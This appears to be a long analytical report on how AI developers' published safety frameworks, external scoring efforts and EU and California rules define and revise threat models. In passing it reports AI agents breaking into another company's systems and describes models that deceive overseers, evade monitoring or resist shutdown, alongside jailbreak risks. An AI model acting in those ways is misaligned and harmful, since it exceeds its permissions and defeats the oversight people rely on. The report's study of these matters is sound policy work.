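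OpenAI raised the Critical threshold for self-improvement. In 2023 fully autonomous AI research was enough, such as finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power that a task needs. Version 2 requires either a "superhuman" research agent or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example. The blogger points out that at that pace, about three generations would pass before anyone could confirm that the model had met the second condition. OpenAI calls that condition a lagging indicator, so any early warning depends on recognising a superhuman research agent.

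### Persuasion

OpenAI left persuasion to its usage rules and other policies outside the framework. It said the framework covers a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion "risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not say which criterion they failed.

The reference to severe harm suggests that OpenAI did not expect persuasion to cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 framework, in which OpenAI described a model with "critical" persuasive ability as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. The blogger thezvi thinks the only technical ground for excluding persuasion is the fifth criterion, since people can often correct a false belief later, but objects that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them not to.

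A third possible reason is that persuasion is hard to measure. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote an anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI who found the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and harder to define than help with weapons or hacking. Yet OpenAI had found persuasion measurable enough to publish grades for real models, though its tests may have been poor. In 2023 it sketched tests of whether a model could obtain login details by phishing or persuade employees to run code with a hidden backdoor, and Axios reports that recent models had reached "medium".

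Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework exists to focus on catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all" of the company's safety work. Among the critics, Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said that persuasion can be existentially dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approach it. The published grades for persuasion had reached "medium", at which OpenAI could still release a model, but the next grade up would have blocked release. None of the replacement measures OpenAI listed sets a level of persuasive ability at which it would withhold a model.

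In 2023, the old category included tests for deception and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access or information. Version 2 still mentions both, but under Research Categories, with deception in "undermining safeguards" and social engineering in "long-range autonomy".

### The end of low and medium

OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" grades because they had played no operational part in its work. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". But the old limit applied to the risk after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with high-risk abilities if its safeguards lowered the grade to "medium" or below.

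OpenAI did change how it shows that its safeguards work. In 2023 it planned to repeat its capability tests on the safeguarded model and check that the grade had fallen to "medium". It now calls that approach "flawed" and assesses each safeguard separately. This makes sense, since a model can fail a test by refusing to answer, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. But outsiders could check the old limit, and OpenAI has replaced it with a judgement, made by its Safety Advisory Group and then its leadership, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this is not much of a commitment, because the framework doesn't specify how confident the company must be.

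### The missing changelog entry

Developers can draw out more of a model's abilities by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a particular kind of task. Fine-tuning a model on biology problems shows what a skilled attacker might get out of it. In 2023 OpenAI promised to run its tests on fine-tuned versions of its models, with all safeguards removed.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had praised this promise while it was in force. He wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had made such a commitment, but that its public reports did not make clear whether the company was keeping it. When version 2 appeared, Adler objected on X that OpenAI no longer had to test fine-tuned versions, and accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Goldman and Kahn, who quote the post, also report that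 he was happy overall to see the framework updated. Their article includes no reply from OpenAI to his objection.

The two texts support his accusation. Version 2 says that testers should match their methods to the access an attacker would have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release. In the most relevant of the twelve changelog entries, OpenAI promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and says it will consider "a range of techniques". The entry does not mention fine-tuning or say that a commitment has become conditional.

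But OpenAI kept part of the commitment. Version 2 still requires it to test a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, which may need separate training. OpenAI must also reassess a model if it later lets customers fine-tune it or releases the weights. It adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. METR's agreement with OpenAI gave the company approval over the published review.

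OpenAI's new rule has a sensible basis, because someone who can only send messages to a hosted model cannot retrain it. But someone who steals the weights can, and the 2023 promise covered that case. The framework's treatment of theft is circular. OpenAI requires its High standard of security once a model reaches a High threshold, but if it assumes during testing that nobody will steal the weights, it may miss the abilities that would have triggered that security.

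Other changes are missing from the changelog too. In 2023 OpenAI promised to repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, and to have qualified outsiders audit its evaluations. Version 2 has no doubling rule, and OpenAI will seek independent evaluation only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". thezvi warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete. OpenAI had introduced it as a list of "key changes" and didn't claim it was complete, but a reader who relied on it would have missed several weakened commitments.

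### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A section headed "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic had added a similar exception in October 2024.

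OpenAI therefore uses two baselines. It compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021, but the safeguards such a model needs can depend on what rivals have released since. In the earlier invented example, skilled teams make two attempts and succeed 5% of the time without AI, or 9% with a rival's model. If a developer allows 0.05 added attacks, its safeguards must hold the teams to a 7.5% success rate, since 2 × 0.025 = 0.05. If the developer measured from the rival's 9% instead, the same limit would permit 11.5%, and a model that brings the teams to 10% would need no safeguards.

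The third condition is meant to prevent this. If "more protective" means a success rate below the rival's, the developer can loosen its safeguards only until the rate is just under 9%. The harm added above the original 5% would still rise from 0.05 to almost 0.08. But the condition compares safeguards, not success rates, so a more capable model could have better safeguards than its rival and still give attackers more help. To close this gap, thezvi proposes also requiring that the model be no more capable than the rival's, as judged by a trusted third party. The blogger likes the duty to announce an adjustment and thinks OpenAI should also have to name the rival.

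Under another passage, which receives less attention, the Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. It does this in every such decision, and OpenAI has no duty to announce it publicly. Rivals can therefore influence what OpenAI judges safe enough even if OpenAI never invokes the exception.

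Goldman and Kahn write that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. The exception covers Critical models, but OpenAI also says it will halt development of any such model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn the exception foreshadowed a race to the bottom. The exception's conditions make an open race harder, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

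### Anthropic's versions 2.1 and 2.2

Anthropic made two smaller revisions that spring, and it recorded both on its policy updates page.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Help for state weapons programmes (version 2.1, 31 March) | No separate threshold | A threshold for substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs" |
| AI research (version 2.1) | Automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress treated together | A separate level for each, with more detail on safeguards |
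| Insiders whom ASL-3 security need not stop (version 2.2, 14 May) | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |

Version 2.1 mostly widened the policy. Anthropic added state weapons programmes to the actors a model might help, and required more than ASL-3 protection for a model that could substantially help such programmes. It also promised to review its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

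Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard, although Anthropic called it a "minor revision". The standard had excluded an employee only if they were both highly sophisticated and recruited by a state. After the change, either condition was enough. The standard therefore no longer covers a skilled engineer who steals a model for a criminal group or out of a personal grievance, or an unsophisticated employee whom a foreign government has blackmailed.

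Anthropic argued that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 comes mainly from jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Once someone posts a jailbreak online, many people with little expertise can use it, whereas only a few employees could steal a model. This argument fits the ASL-3 plans Anthropic published in October 2024, which describe four layers of defence against misuse, from access controls to rapid response to new jailbreaks.

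The argument works best for an employee who steals a model for personal use, since one more attacker adds little to the total. It is much weaker for someone who publishes the weights, because everyone can then use the model without filters, and Anthropic cannot recall the file the way it can fix a jailbreak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of a jailbreak that works for one month and a 2% chance that an employee publishes weights that stay useful for five years. The expected exposure is half a month from the jailbreak and 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 months from the leak, more than twice as much. The comparison would change if jailbreaks were frequent or if better models soon made the stolen one obsolete, so Anthropic needs to estimate likelihood and duration as well as count the people involved.

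The October 2024 plans also included a programme against insider threats, practice attacks that simulated insiders, and a rule that several people must approve access to the weights. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could now say that it met the ASL-3 standard without showing that these measures would stop a sophisticated employee, though it did not have to drop any of them.

Anthropic first applied the standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, eight days after version 2.2 took effect. The timing suggests that it changed the standard while preparing to meet it. This does not show that its security would have failed the earlier wording, and a company may well notice that a requirement is unrealistic only when it tries to meet it. But the relative danger of jailbreaks and theft was just as relevant in October 2024, when Anthropic included its own employees among the attackers. Anthropic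 disclosed the change with a note giving the old and new exclusions and a redline of the full text.

### Google DeepMind adds misalignment and manipulation

Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions mostly widened its framework. In February it added a section on deceptive alignment, the danger that a model deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. The first framework had concentrated on harm from people misusing a model, and the new section covered harm from the model itself. The company set warning levels for a model's ability to understand its own situation and evade oversight. At the first level, it proposed automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning, which works only if that reasoning shows what the model is actually doing.

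In September Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. It also extended its treatment of misalignment to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It now required safety reviews before large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities, as well as before public release.

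Google DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, even though both companies limit their frameworks to severe harm. OpenAI's 2023 scale began with the persuasiveness of a low-quality article, while Google DeepMind covers only manipulation that leads to large-scale harm. OpenAI could have narrowed its category in a similar way by keeping only the top grades. The new level commits Google DeepMind to looking for the danger, but the company still has to decide which situations count as high-stakes and how large a change in belief is "substantial", so it remains unclear how much manipulative ability a model can have before the level applies.

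## 2025 and 2026: voluntary reporting standards and outside scoring

While developers were revising their frameworks, outside researchers began to specify what a good safety report would contain and to score the documents companies had published. Their work shows how much of a developer's threat model readers can find in these documents and whether they can tell when it has changed.

### What STREAM requires of a test report

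McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They objected that system cards often left out how a test worked or how its result led to the company's conclusion. In its report on o3, for example, OpenAI used a published benchmark of laboratory protocols but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This may well have improved the test, but outsiders can follow such a change only if the company documents it.

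STREAM has 28 criteria. Graders give one point for each criterion a report satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing otherwise.

The first criterion covers the threat model. For half a point, the developer must state which ability each test measures, what type of attacker and weapon it has in mind, and which AI abilities would help. For the full point, it must also explain why the test suits that threat and mention any major limitation. The paper's model answer describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the pathogens or toxins that the US government controls most tightly. The budget appears only in the model answer, so a developer that described the attackers only as "novices", with no sum of money or deadline, could still satisfy the criterion's wording.

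To earn the full point on the second criterion, the developer must state what range of scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, justify that range, and say whether it chose the range before or after running the test. In the paper's example, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than real laboratory work.

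Developers must also report how they recruited the people they compare the model with, how well those people scored, and how their version of the test differed from the model's. A developer with no human group must explain why and offer another comparison. This comparison group differs from the baseline in a capability threshold. A model may outscore novices on virology questions without improving their chances of making a weapon. Uplift trials test more directly whether a model improves those chances, but STREAM offers only preliminary guidance on them, in an appendix.

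Five more criteria cover the conclusion. The developer must connect its overall judgement to the test results and state what evidence would have proved the judgement wrong and whether it registered this in advance. It must also predict how models will perform in the near future, disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and report any notable disagreement among them.

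None of STREAM's 28 criteria requires a developer to report what has changed since its last system card. Suppose a company treats scores below 60% as safe in one report, then raises the threshold to 75% in the next after its new model scores 70%. It could earn the full point both times if it justified each threshold and disclosed that it chose the second after the test. Readers could still compare the two reports to find changes in the threat model. A developer gets no credit for a threat model described only in its framework, so every system card that met the standard would include the threat model used for that release.

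McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, so a high grade is no evidence that a model is safe. A developer can satisfy every criterion with a badly designed test if the report gives readers enough detail to see the flaws. The team tried the criteria on several existing system cards and had five people score two of the cards to see whether the wording produced consistent grades. They call the 2025 text "version 1" and expect to revise it.

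### Twelve frameworks and 780 scores

STREAM is a standard for reports on individual models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026), from the risk-management group SaferAI, instead scores twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Each of the 780 scores comes with a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so they describe an ideal that no AI company was close to meeting. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the matter, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

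| Dimension (each a quarter of the total) | Median | Best single company | Best marks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest total (34%), just ahead of OpenAI (33%), and Cohere had the lowest (8%). The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring passage for each criterion from the other frameworks. One of the paper's tables lists this total as 51% instead of 54%, apparently because it uses the best single company's score for risk analysis (28%) instead of the combined score (39%).

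The 54% suggests that companies could promise much more than they do, since each of those promises already appears in some company's framework. It is weaker evidence that they could keep them all. Companies outside the five leading developers earned the top mark on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write. One of them, G42, came third overall with a framework that the paper discloses SaferAI helped to write.

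#### Hazards and threat models

Most developers cover two to four hazards and do not explain why they leave out others. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and G42 scored above 10% for justifying what they exclude. OpenAI scored 50% because it publishes its criteria for including a hazard but does not explain which criteria persuasion and other excluded hazards fail to meet.

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on finding hazards that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored no more than 10%. One of the nine was OpenAI, which had dropped "unknown unknowns" from its framework.

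For threat modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31% and Anthropic 29%, and the lowest score was 4%. Meta describes concrete scenarios, such as an AI system that breaks into a well-defended company network and steals its most valuable secrets without human help. xAI lists five steps by which someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues consider the best published example of a causal pathway. None of the twelve companies gives a probability or severity for its scenarios, so readers cannot tell which dangers a company considers most important or whether its assessment has changed.

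Nine companies also scored 10% or less for tracking changes in the outside world, such as more capable attackers or cheaper ways to draw out a model's abilities. This is a particular problem for companies whose thresholds depend on a baseline that changes over time.

#### Changes between versions

None of the 65 criteria specifically covers how a company records or explains changes to its framework. The evidence on this comes from new versions that xAI and Google DeepMind published during the study. Neither company included a changelog or gave reasons for the changes.

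| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (February to August 2025) | Outside red teams will test safeguards | xAI "may" show outside red teams unredacted publications |
| xAI | Will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind (version 2 to version 3, September 2025) | AI research threshold: substantial acceleration, such as double the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
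| Google DeepMind | Two cyber thresholds, with figures | One shared definition |
| Google DeepMind | No provision about competitors | Can justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils that review decisions | "appropriate governance function" |

Google DeepMind's revision that added harmful manipulation also made several definitions less exact. The company's scores dropped for the passages that became vaguer, but a vaguer definition is not always a weaker one. The revision removed the example of a doubling from the AI research threshold, which could now apply to a smaller acceleration as well as a larger one. However, outsiders no longer have a figure to check the company's decision against.

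The xAI case raises more suspicion. Its February draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI may have removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them or because it had found them badly chosen, but it gave no explanation that would help a reader decide which. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic, which published long arguments for its February 2026 decision to drop its promises to pause unilaterally.

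#### What a score for a document can show

A company can score well for its published policies and still behave badly, or score poorly because it doesn't publish its good internal practices. xAI committed to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without a system card. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying how often it tests its models, and would have scored the same in the year it finished a round of tests three days late. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even one too high to identify a dangerous model in time.

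Rankings depend heavily on what the graders count. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, while the scorecard AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch covers much more than the framework, including safety research and system cards. The comparison gives some support to both methods, since Meta may have written more explicit promises while doing less of the other work that AI Lab Watch scores.

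Under strict scoring of promises, a company that publishes an exact threshold and later removes it can lose marks but still score no lower than a company that never published one. A reader needs a copy of the old version to tell the two companies apart.

### The Future of Life Institute's comparison

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes a comparison of how eight AI companies decide what level of risk is acceptable. It found no public framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, so these three have no published threat model to compare over time.

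Anthropic said it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold for weapons. It keeps a current list of the abilities that concern it and shares the list only with selected organisations, such as government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. The published threshold is therefore a summary of a longer definition that the public cannot see. Anthropic could add abilities to the list or remove them without changing the text of its policy.

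Meta publishes its threat scenarios but withholds the detailed breakdown of how someone could carry them out. Meta says it does this to balance transparency against security. That is a fair reason, because a complete account of how to cause a catastrophe could help someone cause it, but it justifies withholding the details only from the public. STREAM addresses this by having the developer give sensitive details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the system card. In a similar statement, an independent body could confirm that Meta's unpublished breakdown supports its thresholds and report whether Meta had changed it.

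xAI has the opposite problem. Its August 2025 framework gives exact figures: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must lie less than half the time on a benchmark for honesty. The Future of Life Institute objects that xAI does not connect these figures to any threat scenario or safeguard, although the framework does describe a route to a weapon. The connection matters because attackers can ask more than once. If every restricted question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who asked 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Whether that is dangerous depends on how many answers an attacker needs, which is a question for the threat model.

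Outside graders sometimes disagree about what a framework contains. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta sets no safeguard standards tied to its risk thresholds. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for stating how tightly it would restrict access to a model at each level of danger, but only 10% for its standards against misuse. The graders probably disagree in part about whether a sentence such as "access is limited to a small number of experts" counts as a standard.

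### A proposal for safety claims in scientific papers

Better descriptions of safety tests still do not allow outsiders to rerun them. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce, and that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should make reproducibility a condition of publication. Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes ran their own evaluations, but outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety results.

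The proposal, published in May 2026, covers papers arguing that a model is safe enough, below a threshold or fit for release. A test score alone is exempt unless the paper uses it to support such a conclusion. The proposal also covers any paper that reports testing a general-purpose model for weapons uplift, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the paper concludes, so nobody can avoid the rules by leaving the conclusion unstated. The proposal lists five types of claim and the materials a reviewer would need for each.

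| Type of claim | Example | Materials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging method, scoring rules, model version |
| Improvement from training | Training cut toxic output by 80% | Training settings, the reward model that graded answers, test software, the original model |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no weapons uplift above the threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, scope of the test set |
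| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, scoring rules, model version |
| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope and method of the evaluation, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria |

Researchers would normally publish these materials. Where publication would be dangerous, they could show them in confidence to a panel of independent academics and government specialists. If they can do neither, the claim can stay in their report as background, but they may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. In the paper's made-up example, a developer reports that 90 days of monitoring after release found no growing pattern of incidents. Because the developer cannot share the monitoring data, readers should treat the statement as background.

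Each paper would also list its safety claims, an idea that Vishwarupe and colleagues align with STREAM. It would state which version of the model the researchers tested, in what environment, with which components running and with what uncertainty. The list doesn't include attackers, so someone could rerun a test with all the right materials and confirm the score without learning that the developer had stopped considering skilled teams. The red-team materials come closest to exposing a revision, because a developer that has to publish reasons for its uplift threshold will find it harder to change the threshold silently.

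One objection is that companies would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that a company's inability to satisfy even a confidential panel is informative. This is persuasive for research papers, but developers make most of their release claims in system cards, which conferences do not review. The panel would also start with at most five papers a year. It would influence companies mainly by setting an example.

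### Comparing successive texts

Readers can find unannounced changes without the developer's help by saving each version of a document and comparing the text. Critics did this by hand with the 2024 and 2025 frameworks, and automated services now do it for web pages.

ConductAtlas (2026), one such service, compared copies of OpenAI's web page for its Frontier Governance Framework saved on 2 and 4 September 2026. It counted one sentence removed and three modified, and rated the change as low in severity. Its summary wrongly reports that OpenAI removed a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. In the 4 September copy, that link had only moved down the list of related articles when OpenAI added a newer one, and the link that disappeared was to an article about data retention. A reader who relied on the summary might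 have concluded that OpenAI was hiding the incident.

The summary also describes the framework as "unchanged in substance". The comparison cannot support this, because it covered only the saved page, an announcement of eight or nine sentences that links to the framework. OpenAI could have rewritten the entire framework without changing that page. A tracker needs to save the linked file as well, and a person needs to read the differences, because changing a single "will" to "may" matters more than a new list of links.

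Even a careful comparison of the right files will miss a change to an unpublished definition, such as Anthropic's list of worrying abilities, or a company's decision to interpret the same sentence differently. A threshold with a moving baseline can also change meaning without any edit to the text. In the earlier invented example, a developer that compares its model with "existing tools" would report 0.10 added attacks before its rivals' models came out and 0.02 afterwards, although a redline of its framework would show no changes.

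## Laws that require frameworks and their changes to be published

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a company that changed one had to explain the change publicly only if it had promised to. The EU and California have since given some of these promises legal force, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that begin to apply on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers wrote a few of the definitions, such as how many deaths count as a catastrophe, but left developers to choose most of the rest, including which attackers to consider, the baseline for comparison and the capability thresholds.

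### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models on the European market. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, companies can comply with the Act by other means, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

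The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

#### Hazards, scenarios and attackers

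Every signatory must assess four hazards: CBRN weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It cannot leave one out even if the hazard doesn't meet the company's own criteria, which was OpenAI's reason for leaving out persuasion in 2025. Signatories must also look for other hazards, using a list of examples that includes damage to critical infrastructure and concentration of power.

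For each hazard, the company writes risk scenarios, models how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. According to the glossary, this work is often called threat modelling. The company must also define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.

The company still decides much of the content. The number and detail of its scenarios need only be "appropriate", and it can express its risk estimate as a single word such as "moderate". The weapons and cyber hazards include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, but the Code does not specify which tools or year to use as the baseline. A signatory must justify its criteria for acceptable risk, but it could measure against the tools of 2021 or those available today.

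Testers must draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the attackers in the relevant scenario could. A company whose scenarios include only novices can therefore use weaker testing methods than one whose scenarios include skilled teams.

The Code is more specific about theft. Each signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outside groups and insiders. The glossary describes an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and the model itself. Anthropic's May 2025 decision to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" from its ASL-3 security standard would be hard to reconcile with this definition. However, the company could keep the exclusion in a voluntary policy and write a different security goal for the AI Office, the EU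 body that supervises these models.

The security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights. Whenever someone publishes a stronger open model, the duties can therefore stop applying to more closed models without anyone editing a framework.

#### Updates to a framework

A signatory must include a changelog with any update to its framework that gives the version number, the date, and how and why the text changed. The Code makes no exception for small changes. In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks without a changelog or reasons, and in April of that year OpenAI listed only its "key changes". Doing either under the Code would break this rule.

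The company must send the AI Office the full, unredacted text within five business days of approving it internally. The Code does not give the Office power to approve changes beforehand.

Companies must also review their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe a framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. Serious incidents and near misses, including those involving another company's similar model, can trigger a review. The review must list any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. The duty to notify the AI Office covers the framework and its updates but not the review.

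#### Model Reports

A signatory must write a Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable, states the safety margin the signatory applied, and lists foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. Listing these conditions in advance makes them harder for the signatory to dismiss if they occur.

The report must also include the results of the risk modelling, all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. The samples let the AI Office see what the model did as well as how it scored.

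The company must update the report if something seriously undermines the report's justification, such as the model gaining new tools. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. The company must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant about the model has changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". Each update must have its own changelog.

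Each changelog covers a single report, so it may not show a change between models. Suppose a company's report on one model covers skilled teams, while its report on the next covers only novices. The second report has no earlier version to compare with. The company must explain how the new model's design and abilities differ from its earlier models', but it need not explain how the scenarios differ. The AI Office would have to compare the two reports itself to find the change.

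#### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A company can avoid some of this work by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or have passed the full assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison. It can assume this for its own models, but for another company's model it needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights, which largely rules out using a competitor's closed model.

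The new model counts as similarly safe or safer for a particular hazard if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different risk scenario.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

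Such a model needs no independent external evaluation for that hazard. If it qualifies for every hazard, it is also exempt from the six-monthly updates. A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that its risks were unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped.

This rule makes an earlier model the baseline, so it can allow the risk creep described at the start of this report. The Code does not expressly stop a company from using each new model as the reference for the next once the assessment process is complete. The company must allow a safety margin for uncertainty but does not have to compare the latest model with the first.

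The first condition also depends on how carefully the company looks for scenarios. A company that has never considered skilled teams will not foresee a different scenario involving them.

#### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and updates | Full text within five business days of approval | A summary, only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
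| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim report | A summary of risk results and safeguards, under the same condition |
| Permitted removals | For Model Reports, only what national security law requires | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Similarly safe or safer models | A justification for using the exemption | No summary of the Model Report required |

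The public may therefore see much less than the regulator. The duty to publish covers updates but does not expressly cover the changelog. A company could give the AI Office a full explanation of why it dropped an attacker from its threat model and publish only a revised summary.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on these models on 2 August 2026. Article 101 of the Act allows it to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, since the Code is voluntary.

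### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. Unlike the EU Code, it binds every company it covers and gives the public a right to see the framework itself.

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's and counts computing used for later fine-tuning. Only "large frontier developers", whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must publish a framework.

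#### The legal definition of catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
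- acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it leaves out some large ones. If hackers used a model to carry out 200 attacks that each did $10 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. The definition also omits persuasion, and its second item may not cover a hacker who directs the model at every step, because a human is overseeing the model.

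Information does not count towards a catastrophic risk if it is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by showing that another chatbot gives the same answer, as was also the case under Anthropic's first framework. The exemption still covers more information as people publish more, and the law does not address chatbot answers that someone has posted on an ordinary website.

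Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. The law doesn't schedule a similar review of its definition of catastrophic risk.

#### The framework and its changes

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of model weights and management of risks from using its models internally. The law defines the size and type of harm but sets no capability thresholds, so the developer decides what level of capability would make that harm likely enough to need a response. The law also does not require the developer to describe attackers or state a baseline.

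The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The section does not require a changelog, a redline or a copy of the old version, so readers may have to find the changed wording themselves.

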